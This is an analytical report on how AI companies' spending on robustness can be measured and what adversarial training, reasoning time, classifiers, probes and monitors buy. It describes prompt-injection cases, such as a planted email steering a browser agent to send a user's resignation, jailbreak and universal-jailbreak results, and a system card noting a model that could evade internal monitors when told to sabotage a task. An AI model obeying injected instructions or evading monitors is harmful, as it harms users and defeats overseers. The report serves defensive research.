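Even if OpenAI had kept the pledge, the promised compute would soon have been much less than 20% of its total. The pledge covered 20% of the compute secured by July 2023, and AI companies have been adding chips very quickly. If a company's compute triples every year, a fifth of what it had at the start is less than 1% of what it has three years later. The pledge also concerned loss of control, so a researcher who recorded it as a 20% investment in robustness would have been wrong about what the compute was for and whether OpenAI provided it.

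### Publications, staff, bounties and grades

Outsiders who can't see safety budgets have to use stand-ins, and publications are the easiest to count. One informal count covered 59 posts on OpenAI's blog from 2016 to 2025, 86 on Anthropic's from 2021 to 2025, and 233 papers in Google DeepMind's index from 2023 onwards. A language model classified each one by its title as safety, capabilities or other. The safety share rose over time at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell steadily at Anthropic. The three companies' uncertainty ranges overlapped or nearly did, so the count is too imprecise to rank them with any confidence.

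The fall at Anthropic may be an artefact, because the company publishes many of its safety results on a separate site that the count left out. Google DeepMind's index includes many scientific papers unrelated to commercial language models, which lower the share about safety and make it harder to compare with other companies. Titles are also a poor guide to a project's size, so a short blog post counts as much as a project that occupied twenty people for a year.

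Secrecy distorts the numbers further. Laboratories publish little of the research that makes their best models more capable, but they have good reason to publish safety research, which improves their reputation and gives rivals less of an advantage. Suppose that safety makes up 10% of a company's research, and that the company publishes 80% of its safety research and 10% of the rest. Safety then accounts for

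(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 47%

of what it publishes. If it starts publishing 20% of the rest, the figure drops to 31%, though its researchers are doing exactly what they did before. A count of publications is therefore mostly a measure of what companies choose to reveal.

Headcount is a closer measure of actual effort, especially for work that needs few chips. But a job title is weak evidence of whether someone works on attacks. Ten people who study whether models deceive their developers count the same as ten who build classifiers. Headcount can also change faster than the models do. If a provider moves fifty researchers from capabilities to safety, its safety headcount rises immediately, but any effect on its models may take months to appear.

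High total bounty payments can be a good or bad sign. Suppose a provider offers $20,000 for each working jailbreak and pays out $60,000 in a year. Three people may have succeeded out of thousands of skilled people who tried, or out of only four. If the model had been weaker, the provider would have paid more and appeared to invest more in safety. The price per finding is more informative than the total because it shows how much the provider is willing to pay to learn about one weakness. It would be more useful still alongside the number of people who tried.

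Some providers report red-team hours in their system cards, the documents that accompany new models. These hours are at least spent testing for attacks. But an hour from a specialist in biology or computer security is not equivalent to an hour from someone following a script, and testing done after the provider has fixed its release date may change nothing. To count the hours as safety investment, one would need to know who did the testing, which version of the system they tested, and whether the provider had time to act on the results.

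Graded indexes combine many signs of this kind. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, selects indicators, gathers evidence on each company and publishes grades with the help of an independent review panel. This has an advantage over counting, since a panel can recognise that a long policy has little substance. But a broad grade reflects good conduct in general, and a company might earn a better one through clearer reporting or stronger governance without making its models any harder to attack. Using a grade to measure spending would also be circular if the evidence behind it includes robustness tests, because companies with robust models would appear to spend more on safety simply because their models were robust.

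### Delay and lost sales

Delays and lost sales may be among the largest safety investments. In his November 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. The newest example is a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, in its next model's pretraining, the first stage of training. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reposts the passage in which Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay and calls it very substantial in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

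A simple way to price such a delay is

cost of delay = weeks of delay × extra sales per week from the new model

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue comes to about $1.3 billion a week. If the new model would have raised sales by 10%, a six-week delay would cost about $780 million in revenue; at 2%, it would cost about $155 million. The higher figure is three times the rough estimate above for a year of safety research compute, and the lower one is well below it. The cost depends on how much the model would have raised sales during those six weeks, which nobody can observe because the release was delayed.

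The formula also leaves out competition. A delay costs the company less if customers wait for the new model, since they only postpone their spending, and more if they switch to a rival, since they may never return. The launch may also be delayed by less than the six weeks lost at the start of training, if the company can make up some of the time later.

Very little of this delay counts as investment in robustness. Amodei says its main purposes are to better secure the model's weights, or parameters, and to improve its alignment. Securing the weights helps against an attacker who would steal the model and strip out its safeguards, but not against a paying customer who tries to jailbreak it. If the next model is no harder to jailbreak after the six-week delay, that result would not show whether spending on robustness works.

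Amodei has also listed decisions from the past year that he considers commercially costly and good for safety. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces and discusses the list, which includes delaying a model named Mythos, declining to sell to companies based in China, supporting a Californian AI law, and placing very strict biological safeguards on Anthropic's models. Of these, the biological safeguards are most clearly an investment in robustness. They also hinder biologists with innocent questions, some of whom presumably take their business elsewhere.

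Mowshowitz accepts that these decisions cost Anthropic a good deal, but thinks other considerations forced several of them. Lost sales from a delayed launch should count as safety investment only for the part of the delay that the company accepted for safety's sake. If it would have postponed the launch anyway, say because it was short of chips, the lost sales don't count, even if it used the extra weeks for safety testing. Outsiders can rarely make this distinction, because they usually see only the actual launch date.

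### A ledger for spending on robustness

A provider could record its spending in a form that researchers can use. The ledger below, in which all amounts are invented, covers one model for one year and includes only the additional cost of resisting attackers. For training, this is the actual cost minus the cost of the same training without attacks, which avoids having to decide whether training with two purposes counts as safety work. Research on models' own goals belongs in a separate account.

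| Item | One-off cost | Cost per million queries | What outsiders may see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | $3 million | None | A description in the system card |
| Classifiers | $2 million to build and test | $200 in compute | Research papers, blocked requests |
| Red team before release | $1 million | None | Hours or number of testers |
| Bounties | $1 million | None | Price per finding |
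| Staff review of flagged conversations | None | $50 | Closed accounts |
| Two-week delay | $8 million in lost sales | None | The launch date |
| Over-refusal | None | $50 in lost sales | Refusals of harmless requests |
| **Total** | **$15 million** | **$300** | |

The two columns of costs have to stay separate because

total cost = one-off cost + cost per query × number of queries

A small provider that answers a billion queries a year would spend $15.3 million on safeguards, almost all of it one-off. A large provider with identical safeguards and a hundred billion queries would spend $45 million, two thirds of it on running costs. The large provider would spend three times as much in total but about a thirty-fourth as much per query, even though an attacker would face the same defences at both. A fair comparison therefore treats one-off costs and running costs per query separately.

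Dean and Larsen's made-up company shows the same effect in compute. In a second version of their example, the company moves compute from capabilities research to other uses. The share for serving customers rises from 19% to 51%, and the share for classifiers rises from 4% to 11%. The classifier share almost triples, but it is still about a fifth of the share for serving customers, so each query gets roughly the same protection as before.

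Each entry should also name the model version and the kind of misuse it concerns, so that readers don't compare it with a test of a different version or kind of misuse. It should include a date, because a fix introduced after a test cannot have affected the result.

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes compute disclosures checked by outside auditors. Such disclosures could help fill in the rows for training and classifiers, but would leave most of the other rows blank. Westover and Sheffield, whose definitions are meant for slowing down AI development, treat activities that use little compute as negligible. That suits their purpose, but a red team can find a serious weakness with hardly any compute. In the invented ledger, red-teaming, bounties and the delay make up $10 million of the $15 million in one-off costs, and even a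 perfectly accurate compute account would leave out nearly all of that $10 million.

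## Does more adversarial training make a model harder to attack?

Adversarial training means training a model on attacks made against it so that it learns to resist them. It is one of the few safety investments that researchers have increased step by step while measuring the resources an attacker needs. In small models, more adversarial training reliably increases those resources, although they rise more slowly than the resources the defender needs. Tests of commercial models usually compare only two versions, and the size of the improvement depends heavily on which attack the testers use.

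### The training loop

Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its loss, a number that measures how far its answers are from the desired ones. Adversarial training tries to reduce the loss on the worst input an attacker can find:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over a in A of L(θ, x + a, y) ]

Here θ is the model's parameters, x an ordinary input, y the desired answer and L the loss. A is the set of changes the attacker may make, and x + a is the input after one such change. For example, x could be an email, y an accurate summary of it, and a an instruction hidden in the email. The attacker looks for the change that causes the highest loss (the "max"), and the developer looks for the parameters that make this worst-case loss as small as possible on average (the "min").

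Nobody can calculate the inner maximum for a language model. Even an attacker who may add only ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10^47 possibilities. Developers therefore search for strong attacks and train on the best ones they find:

1. Attack the current version of the model.
2. Pair each attacked input with the answer the model should have given.
3. Train the model on a mixture of these pairs and ordinary examples, so that it doesn't forget its normal work.
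4. Return to the first step, because the new version has different weaknesses.

The search for attacks during training can only underestimate the model's maximum loss. Its loss on the attacks it trained on can therefore fall to almost nothing while an attack the search never tried still works, so it is important to test the model on attacks held out of training.

Most of the compute in adversarial training probably goes into searching for attacks. Training on an example takes about three times as much computation as running the model on it once. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) trained on 1,000 examples in each round, equivalent to about 3,000 runs. Each round also added 200 new attacked examples. With their strongest attack, each of these took up to 64 steps of 128 runs, for a total of up to about 1.6 million runs per round. Reusing earlier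 calculations greatly reduces the computation needed for many of these runs, but the search would still take several times as much as the training.

### What happens when both sides spend more

Howe and colleagues, most of them at FAR.AI, started their project in 2023, presented early results in 2024 and published the final version in 2025. They used ten models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters from Pythia, an openly documented family, and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

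In most of the researchers' tests, the models sorted texts into two classes. These six tasks included recognising spam, telling positive film reviews from negative ones, and judging which of two AI conversations was less harmful. An attack succeeded if the model classified a text correctly before the attack and wrongly after it, so the researchers could easily count successes without an error-prone grader. A seventh task tested whether models refused harmful requests. Each of the three attacks added a short string to the text. One used random strings, one used gradients to find a string, and one searched for a string without gradients. The researchers varied attack compute by changing the number of attack steps, and defence compute by changing the number of training rounds.

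Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably more robust. On film reviews, the gradient-based attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million.

Attack compute had a much steadier effect. If p is the attack success rate, the results roughly followed

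log(p / (1 − p)) = a × log(attack compute) + b

When the success rate p is small, it is therefore roughly proportional to compute raised to the power a. If a = 1, doubling the compute would raise p from 1% to about 2%.

On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training cut the attack success rate from over 90% to under 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on ordinary texts usually stayed the same or improved. The training also took little compute compared with pretraining. On the spam task, adversarial training with 0.001% of the pretraining compute cut the success rate of a fixed-strength attack from 50% to under 10%. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but they used more compute overall because each round took much more.

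To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues calculated how much compute an attacker needed for a 2% success rate after different amounts of training. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the results for each model size lie close to a straight line, so

attacker's compute = c × (defender's compute)^s

where s is the slope. It was below 1 for every model size studied. Suppose it were 0.5. Doubling the training compute would then raise the attacker's cost by only 41%, and the defender would have to spend four times as much to double it. If both sides doubled their compute, the attacker would have more than enough to make up for the extra training, and the success rate would rise.

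Larger models took more compute to attack than smaller models defended with the same amount of compute. Howe and colleagues suggest that if the trend continues, attacking could eventually take more compute than defending. That is a long extrapolation from models with at most 12 billion parameters, most of which only classified text. In *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, a talk on the early results, Gleave (2024) added that larger models are also more valuable to attack, which could cancel out the advantage.

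Gleave described the compute an attacker needs as rising in proportion to the defender's, which is more favourable to the defender than the final slopes. He also said the defence used orders of magnitude more compute than an attack. That gap matters less to a commercial provider, because it trains the model once and every attacker then faces the result. Training that uses as much compute as 10,000 attacks may be worthwhile for a model that faces a million, but it is much less worthwhile if one attacker finds a universal jailbreak and shares it with everyone else.

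Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reanalysed the public Pythia data after registering the method in advance. The compute needed to bring the attack success rate below 10% grew as

(number of parameters)^0.60

with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. A model ten times as large would therefore need about four times as much adversarial training. Pretraining compute grows tenfold over the same range, because all Pythia models read the same amount of text, so robustness would take up a shrinking share of the budget. This supports the more hopeful part of the original findings. But the safety target is fixed, so the result does not cover attackers who increase their own spending, and the training recipe varied with model size. Canale makes no claim about current frontier models.

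In *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) found that, among models small enough for a phone, robustness was more closely related to training data and methods than to size. They tested 59 models with up to five billion parameters against 12 attacks. In 61% of the models, the attacks succeeded more than 40% of the time on average. More training text helped against simple attacks but not against advanced ones. Models that had learned only from example answers were mostly 10–40% more robust than versions that had also learned from preferences between answers, much as Ehghaghi and colleagues found for Tulu 3.

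### Unfamiliar attacks

Howe and colleagues also tested their models on attacks not used in training. Training on the gradient-based attack protected models of every size against the weaker search without gradients. Training on random strings gave less protection against the gradient-based attack, whose success rate fell from above 95% to below 75% for small models. Large models benefited even less.

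Moving the attack string could make the training ineffective. During training, the string had always been at the end of the text. When the researchers inserted it 90% of the way through, large models kept most of their robustness and small models kept less. When they put it at the beginning, no model reliably resisted it, whatever its size. Few people would consider a moved string a new kind of attack, so a provider can't rely on intuition to judge which attacks its training covers.

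Other evidence on small models is similar. Wang and colleagues found that adversarial training helped against attacks like those used in training but did little against attacks spread over a conversation. In the Qwen3 comparison described earlier, extra safety training even made gradient-based attacks more successful.

### Training Gemini against prompt injection

Google DeepMind has published unusually detailed results for a commercial model. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when a user asks Gemini to summarise an email or calendar invitation that contains a hidden instruction to send private information, such as a passport number, to an attacker.

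The team wrote varied conversations in which Gemini uses tools such as email, and ran automated attacks to find hidden instructions that the model obeyed. They then added a warning to the prompt to get better answers, and kept only the responses that ignored the attack. They trained Gemini 2.5 on these examples and also used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good responses.

The table compares the success rates of three automated attacks on Gemini 2.0 and 2.5. The attacks were adaptive, meaning that the testers searched again for instructions that worked on Gemini 2.5.

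| Class of attack | Email, 2.0 → 2.5 | Calendar, 2.0 → 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Natural language, first method | 99.8% → 53.6% | 100% → 94.6% |
| Natural language, second method | 66.2% → 40.8% | 96.8% → 59.6% |
| Random-looking strings | 74.8% → 4.2% | 98.6% → 0% |

The training included the email tool but not the calendar tool, yet the average attack success rate fell by about 47 percentage points for both, from 80% to 33% for email and from 98% to 51% for the calendar. The benefit therefore carried over to a tool that was not in the training. However, one attack on the calendar still worked 94.6% of the time, and a real attacker would choose that one. Developing it took 2,160 queries, half the 4,320 needed for Gemini 2.0.

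The same three attack methods were used to produce the training data and to test the result, and Shi and colleagues say that the protection against unknown attacks can't be quantified. They also ran a fixed set of 1,799 prompts with attacks developed against Gemini 2.0, using five tools that were left out of the training. The success rate fell from 92% to 18%, but they write that they would have overestimated the new model's robustness if they had stopped at this test.

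Gemini 2.5 differs from 2.0 in many other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training. Shi and colleagues think the newer model's greater capability probably made it more vulnerable to natural-language attacks. If so, the training may have helped more than the table suggests. Testing Gemini 2.5 without the adversarial training would have shown how much the training helped.

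Adding a warning not to reveal private information takes far fewer resources than adversarial training, and it worked better against the most successful attack. With the warning and no adversarial training, that attack succeeded 10.8% of the time on Gemini 2.0's calendar tool. On Gemini 2.5, with both defences, it succeeded 6.2% of the time. A provider that already used the warning would therefore have reduced the attack's success rate by only another 4.6 percentage points by moving to the newly trained model. However, the warning can stop users from sharing their own information on purpose, and Shi and colleagues suspect that it would work less well against more complicated attacks.

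### OpenAI's automated attackers

To protect the agent in its Atlas browser, OpenAI trains a language model to attack it, as described in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025). The agent can read web pages, click and type on a user's behalf. The attacking model proposes a hidden instruction, and a simulator runs the agent to show how it would react. The attacking model then revises the instruction and tests it again, several times, before choosing a final version. It can also read the agent's private reasoning, which outside attackers can't do.

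In one attack found this way, the user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, but a planted email made it send the user's resignation to the chief executive. Some of the attacks used strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human red-teaming or in outside reports. OpenAI then trains the agent on attacks that still succeed, and by December 2025 it had given all Atlas users a newly trained version. The post is evidence that OpenAI invested in safety and found real weaknesses, but it contains no success rates from before and after the training, so it doesn't show how much harder Atlas became to attack.

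OpenAI researchers later published such figures for a different model, GPT-5-Mini. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained it to give OpenAI's instructions the highest priority, followed by the app developer's, the user's, and finally any in text from web pages and other tools. A model that keeps to this order should resist both jailbreaks and prompt injections, since both use a lower-priority instruction to try to override a higher one.

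Each training task gives GPT-5-Mini a deliberately simple rule, such as keeping a PIN secret or including the word "kiwi" in every answer. A short program can check whether the model obeyed, which avoids training it to satisfy a faulty grader. A second model, which has no safeguards, writes messages designed to make GPT-5-Mini break the rule and revises them after seeing the results.

The most demanding test used 127 paid workers, who could keep refining their attacks and shared a bounty, usually $510, for each combination of model and task type they broke. They succeeded on 36.2% of tasks with the original model and 11.7% with the trained one, even though they made more attempts per task on the trained one (52 instead of 33). Breaking a task therefore took about 448 attempts after the training, roughly five times the 91 it took before. This is stronger evidence for adversarial training than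 the Gemini comparison, because the two versions differ only in the additional training. The workers' attacks were new to the model, but it had seen the types of task before.

The training also helped with tasks it had not covered. In an internal test, the model resisted 100% of a fixed set of prompt injections like the one OpenAI demonstrated on Atlas, up from 44%. On a public benchmark, the share it resisted rose only from 88% to 91%.

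One of the more surprising gains from the training was in following safety rules. Deliberative Alignment, the OpenAI training technique described earlier, can work only if the model keeps to its written safety rules when a user tries to argue it out of them. Guo and colleagues gave GPT-5-Mini a written safety policy and tested it on difficult conversations. Unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% before the training to 0.7% after it. The training had included no jailbreaks, because a simple program can't judge whether an answer is harmful. Practice at tasks like protecting a PIN therefore seems to have helped the model follow a safety policy. The researchers suggest that it learned to treat an unsafe request as a conflict between the user's instructions and the policy.

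The trained model still had weaknesses. When Guo and colleagues stopped training it and instead used reinforcement learning to improve an attacking model, the attack success rate started low and gradually rose. Howe and colleagues found the same pattern in much smaller models, where an attacker who uses more compute does better even against an adversarially trained model.

Google and OpenAI each compared one trained model with one earlier model. Their results are good evidence that some adversarial training helps, but they don't show how much a second round of the same size would add. Guo and colleagues' tests of extra defences, such as repeating the rules or having a second model rewrite the answer, weakly suggest diminishing returns. Some of these defences made the original model more robust and only slightly less capable. On the trained model, they added little robustness and reduced ability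 more, and some made it both less robust and less capable.

### The price in usefulness

Guo and colleagues tried to prevent over-refusal by including tasks in which a harmless request looks forbidden and refusing counts as a failure, such as a request for a password that isn't confidential. With these tasks, the model scored 94.1% on robustness, 95.0% on over-refusal tests (where higher is better) and 77.3% on helpfulness. Without them, robustness was slightly higher, at 95.7%, but the over-refusal score fell to 83.1% and helpfulness to 61.3%.

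Even the better version made GPT-5-Mini somewhat worse at ordinary conversation, though its scores in science and mathematics hardly changed. On questions typical of ChatGPT conversations, its answers beat those of an older OpenAI model 66% of the time, down from 71%. A measure of how well users like its style fell from 0.46 to 0.40. For a provider with many paying customers, declines in quality of this size could easily cost more than the training.

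Shi and colleagues report no noticeable loss of ability from adversarial training, and Google included the adversarial data in Gemini's regular training. They cite Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on a public leaderboard, which matched those of other top models. This shows that an adversarially trained model can be competitive, which is probably what a provider most wants to know, but a strong model could lose a little ability and still score well.

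### Does more reasoning time help?

Providers can also use compute to improve robustness while the model is answering. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) let OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini reason for longer before answering. A variety of attacks succeeded less often, and in many cases the success rate approached zero as reasoning time increased. They had done no adversarial training for these tasks, so extra reasoning might appear to be a substitute for it.

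Attacks through images were among the important exceptions. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, point out that one set of altered images fooled an OpenAI reasoning model 46% of the time, and still 39% of the time with the most reasoning tested. They suggest that reasoning helps a model follow a protective rule, such as ignoring any text in an image, but only if the model can make sense of the attacked image. Adversarial training can give it that ability.

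To test this, they attacked three related image-reading models with no, moderate and heavy adversarial training, and measured how strongly each resisted producing a sentence chosen by the attacker. Telling the model to ignore text in the image raised the heavily trained model's resistance score from 12.4 to 21.1. The moderately trained model's score rose only from 7.0 to 7.2, and the attack still succeeded against the untrained model. In a separate experiment, a reasoning model gained little robustness from more reasoning until the researchers had adversarially trained the part that processes images. For images, at least, adversarial training and longer reasoning seem to work best together, and a provider that pays only for longer reasoning may gain little robustness.

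In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu and Xiang (2025) found that smaller open models, including versions of Qwen3, can also become more robust with more reasoning. But if the attacker can see the intermediate reasoning, more reasoning consistently makes the models less robust. OpenAI does not show outsiders its models' full reasoning, which should help. However, Wu and Xiang warn that attackers may be able to extract hidden reasoning, and that models that use tools while they reason can be vulnerable even if their reasoning stays hidden.

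Extra reasoning costs the provider money with every answer, unlike adversarial training. If it costs a tenth of a cent each time, a provider that gives ten billion answers a year would pay $10 million, nearly all of it for users who aren't attacking the model. Those users may get better answers, so counting the whole $10 million as safety spending would be misleading.

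## What do classifiers and monitors add, and what do they cost to run?

Like extra reasoning, a classifier that screens every exchange adds to the provider's computing costs for every answer. In Anthropic's tests, classifiers stopped far more attacks than refusal training did, and a new design cut the compute they need by more than 95%. The main remaining drawbacks are that some innocent users have their requests blocked and staff have to sort real attacks from false alarms.

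### What a classifier reads

A classifier gives each exchange a score for how likely it is to be harmful. If the score passes a threshold, the system blocks the exchange or sends it on for a closer look. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also stops more harmless requests. Classifiers differ mainly in what they read:

- Input classifiers read the request before the model answers it.
- Output classifiers read the answer, usually while the model is still writing it.
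- Exchange classifiers read the answer together with the request.
- Reasoning monitors read the model's written reasoning and, if it is working as an agent, its actions.
- Probes read the numbers that the model computes internally as it works.

Chat products show an answer word by word, so an output classifier has to check the answer before it is complete. The classifier in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates after every token how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and cuts the answer off once the estimate is too high.

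The simplest probe calculates, for each token t,

score = σ(w · aₜ + b)

where aₜ is the list of internal signals at that token, w and b are numbers learned in training, and σ converts the result into a probability. The main model has already computed the signals, so a probe costs almost nothing. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, give the example of an open model with 27 billion parameters. A probe on it needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about eight billion, or 21,000 times as many. Single tokens can produce misleading scores, so the researchers average the scores of neighbouring tokens.

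Reasoning monitors work only if the model writes down what it is doing. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers told it to sabotage a task. Money spent on this kind of monitor may therefore buy less protection as models improve.

### The 2025 Constitutional Classifiers

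Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic trained their classifiers from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what to allow and what to block. On chemical weapons, for example, the list allows explaining the properties of household chemicals but blocks helping to purify restricted chemicals. A model without refusal training wrote requests and answers for each category. The team then translated and reworded these examples, added known types of jailbreak, had a model invent further attacks, and mixed in harmless text. To cover a new threat, a provider can change the list and generate new examples, which is much faster than collecting them by hand.

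The paper's best-known results come from two different systems. The first was a prototype that 405 people were invited to attack. About 183 took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417) trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unrestricted model gives. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, which made it impractical as a commercial product.

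The second system used smaller classifiers, a longer list of harmless topics and different thresholds, and covered only chemical weapons. It reduced the success rate of held-out jailbreak attempts from 86% to under 5%. It refused an additional 0.38% of the 5,000 ordinary conversations sampled and added 23.7% to the compute needed to answer. Refusals of harmless chemistry questions rose more noticeably. The system was practical, but it was tested only automatically. Some of the attacks targeted classifiers in general, but no attacker could study this system and adapt to it.

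Sharma and colleagues also compared the layers of defence, using a sample of the prompts from the human attackers:

| Defence | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | about 16% |
| Refusal training | about 14% |
| Refusal training and input classifier | 2% |
| Refusal training, input and output classifiers | 0.5% |

The attackers wrote these prompts to get past all the layers together, so they are not a neutral test of any single layer. Many attackers had reworded the questions until they were nearly harmless, which probably explains why even the undefended model "failed" only 16% of the time. Still, classifiers blocked nearly all of the attacks that got past refusal training.

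There is also direct, though narrow, evidence that investing more in the same design helps. Classifiers caught more attacks at a fixed rate of false alarms when they were larger, or when they were trained on more examples or more varied ones.

### How the price fell

When Anthropic tested the separate input and output classifiers further, attackers got past them by disguising answers so they looked harmless to a classifier that couldn't see the request. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the pair with a single exchange classifier. It was harder to fool but took 50% more compute, because a larger model had to read every answer.

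They recovered the cost with a cascade, in which a cheap classifier screens everything and passes only doubtful exchanges to an expensive one:

cost per exchange = c₁ + e × c₂

Here c₁ is the cost of the first check, c₂ the cost of the second, and e the share of exchanges that the first check sends to the second. The first check can flag exchanges more readily because a false alarm triggers the second check instead of a refusal. In the first cascade, c₁ was about a third of c₂, and e was about 10%. The total cost was therefore about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times c₂, and the first check accounted for 77% of it.

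The final system makes the first check cheaper by using a probe, which checks every exchange and passes about 5.5% on to the classifier. Since c₁ is now close to zero, the running cost is about 0.055 times c₂, an eighth of what it was. For the exchanges passed on, the system averages the probe's and classifier's scores, giving the probe slightly more weight. This works better than combining two separate classifiers because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

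Anthropic had people attack all four systems. In the table, a serious weakness is an attack that got answers to more than five of the eight test questions, with at least half the detail an unrestricted model would give.

| System | Compute (oldest = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Per million attack queries | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 18.7 | 0.073% |
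| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Compute use certainly fell. Some of the drop came from newer models and more efficient software, since the updated second classifier used a third as much compute as the old exchange classifier even without a cascade.

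The improvement in robustness is likely but less certain, because the evidence for it is a handful of discovered weaknesses. If the newest system had been exactly as weak as the oldest, a test of this size would have found at most one serious weakness about 12% of the time. The systems are also hard to compare directly because they guarded different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the attackers' rewards and half of the questions.

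The red team also found fewer of the most serious attacks, universal jailbreaks that got answers to all eight questions, against the newer systems. It found four against the oldest system, after an average of 27 hours' work each, and one against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. It found none against the two cascades, despite spending an estimated 1,736 hours on the newest. Experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the first cascade, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

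The 2025 prototype withstood thousands of hours of attack while refusing 44% of traffic, but a version that refused 0.073% did not. The two tests differed in other ways, but some of the prototype's strength probably came from refusing so much.

Over-refusal fell by about a third between Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design and their newest system, and the two systems in between refused even less than the newest one. They compare the newest system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, a more than sevenfold drop, but their own version of the older design is a fairer baseline.

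The compute figures are relative to the older classifiers, not to the compute used to run Claude. If the oldest system added 23.7% to Claude's compute, as the practical version did in 2025, the newest would add about 0.8%. This is a rough estimate because both the classifiers and the models they guard have changed.

Classifiers can also make successful attacks less useful, because the methods that evade them can worsen the model's answers. Two of the attacks that could evade the older classifiers reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%. These relative losses of accuracy, called jailbreak taxes, were 56% and 34%.

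### OpenAI's layers

OpenAI also combines refusals with real-time classifiers and later checks on accounts. Its classifiers monitor Astra's internal signals, and if a harmful answer seems to be coming, the system stops showing text to the user while a separate check reviews it. This follows the same principle of running the check that needs less compute first. Cunningham and colleagues note that the first check in an earlier OpenAI system detected only whether the topic was biology. Anthropic's looks for signs of a jailbreak. A topic filter is simple and hard to bypass with a persuasive prompt, but it also sends harmless biology questions, such as students' homework, to the second stage.

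OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests with cyber jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This measures the model's own refusals, so it does not show how much the classifiers add. That depends on whether the classifiers miss the same attacks that fool the model. Suppose a classifier misses 5% of attacks. If its misses are independent of the model's, about 0.4% of attacks (8.5% × 5%) get past both. If every attack it misses also fools the model, 5% do. OpenAI trains Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers so that the two are less likely to share weaknesses.

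A second kind of monitor checks Astra's reasoning and actions for signs that the agent is exceeding its instructions, for example by sending sensitive data somewhere without permission. OpenAI built it to catch misaligned behaviour, but a successful prompt injection would often produce similar signs. The monitor runs alongside the agent, so some harm can happen before it intervenes.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the compute needed for this monitoring of customers' use as "significant". For OpenAI's internal training and testing, monitoring takes a fifth of the monitored compute, as mentioned earlier. In this internal work, OpenAI runs internal-signal classifiers on every token and passes suspicious activity to automated investigators, which use progressively more compute. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they establish within 30 minutes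 that the alarm is false. Constantin reported that customers will not pay for the extra compute.

A fifth is far more than the roughly 0.8% estimated for Anthropic's newest classifiers, but the two figures are for different tasks. Investigating a long series of actions by an agent probably takes much more reading than scoring one answer.

### Ten thousand false alarms a day

Even an excellent classifier produces mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose a provider handles 10 million queries a day, 1 in 100,000 of them is harmful, and a classifier catches 95% of the harmful ones and flags 0.1% of the rest. Then each day brings

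true alarms = 100 × 0.95 = 95

false alarms = 9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000

Fewer than one in a hundred alarms is real. Catching the five harmful queries that the classifier still misses would hardly change that proportion, but halving the rate of false alarms would almost double it. Once a classifier catches most attacks, reducing false alarms is often more useful than catching the rest.

If the system automatically blocks everything it flags, it will block 10,000 innocent requests every day. That may be acceptable for a provider this size, particularly if most of those users can rephrase successfully. But a provider that wants to close the accounts of real attackers, or learn from new attacks, needs someone to review the flagged requests.

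If a reviewer takes three minutes per alarm and costs $40 an hour, reviewing all 10,095 alarms takes about 505 hours and costs about $20,000 a day. Suppose the main model costs one cent per query, or $100,000 a day. Classifiers with the 2025 overhead would then add about $24,000 a day in compute, slightly more than the cost of the reviewers. With an overhead of 0.8%, the classifiers would add only about $800 a day, and the reviewers would cost about 25 times as much. A provider that spent only $50 per million queries on review, as in the invented ledger above, could check about 250 of the alarms a day.

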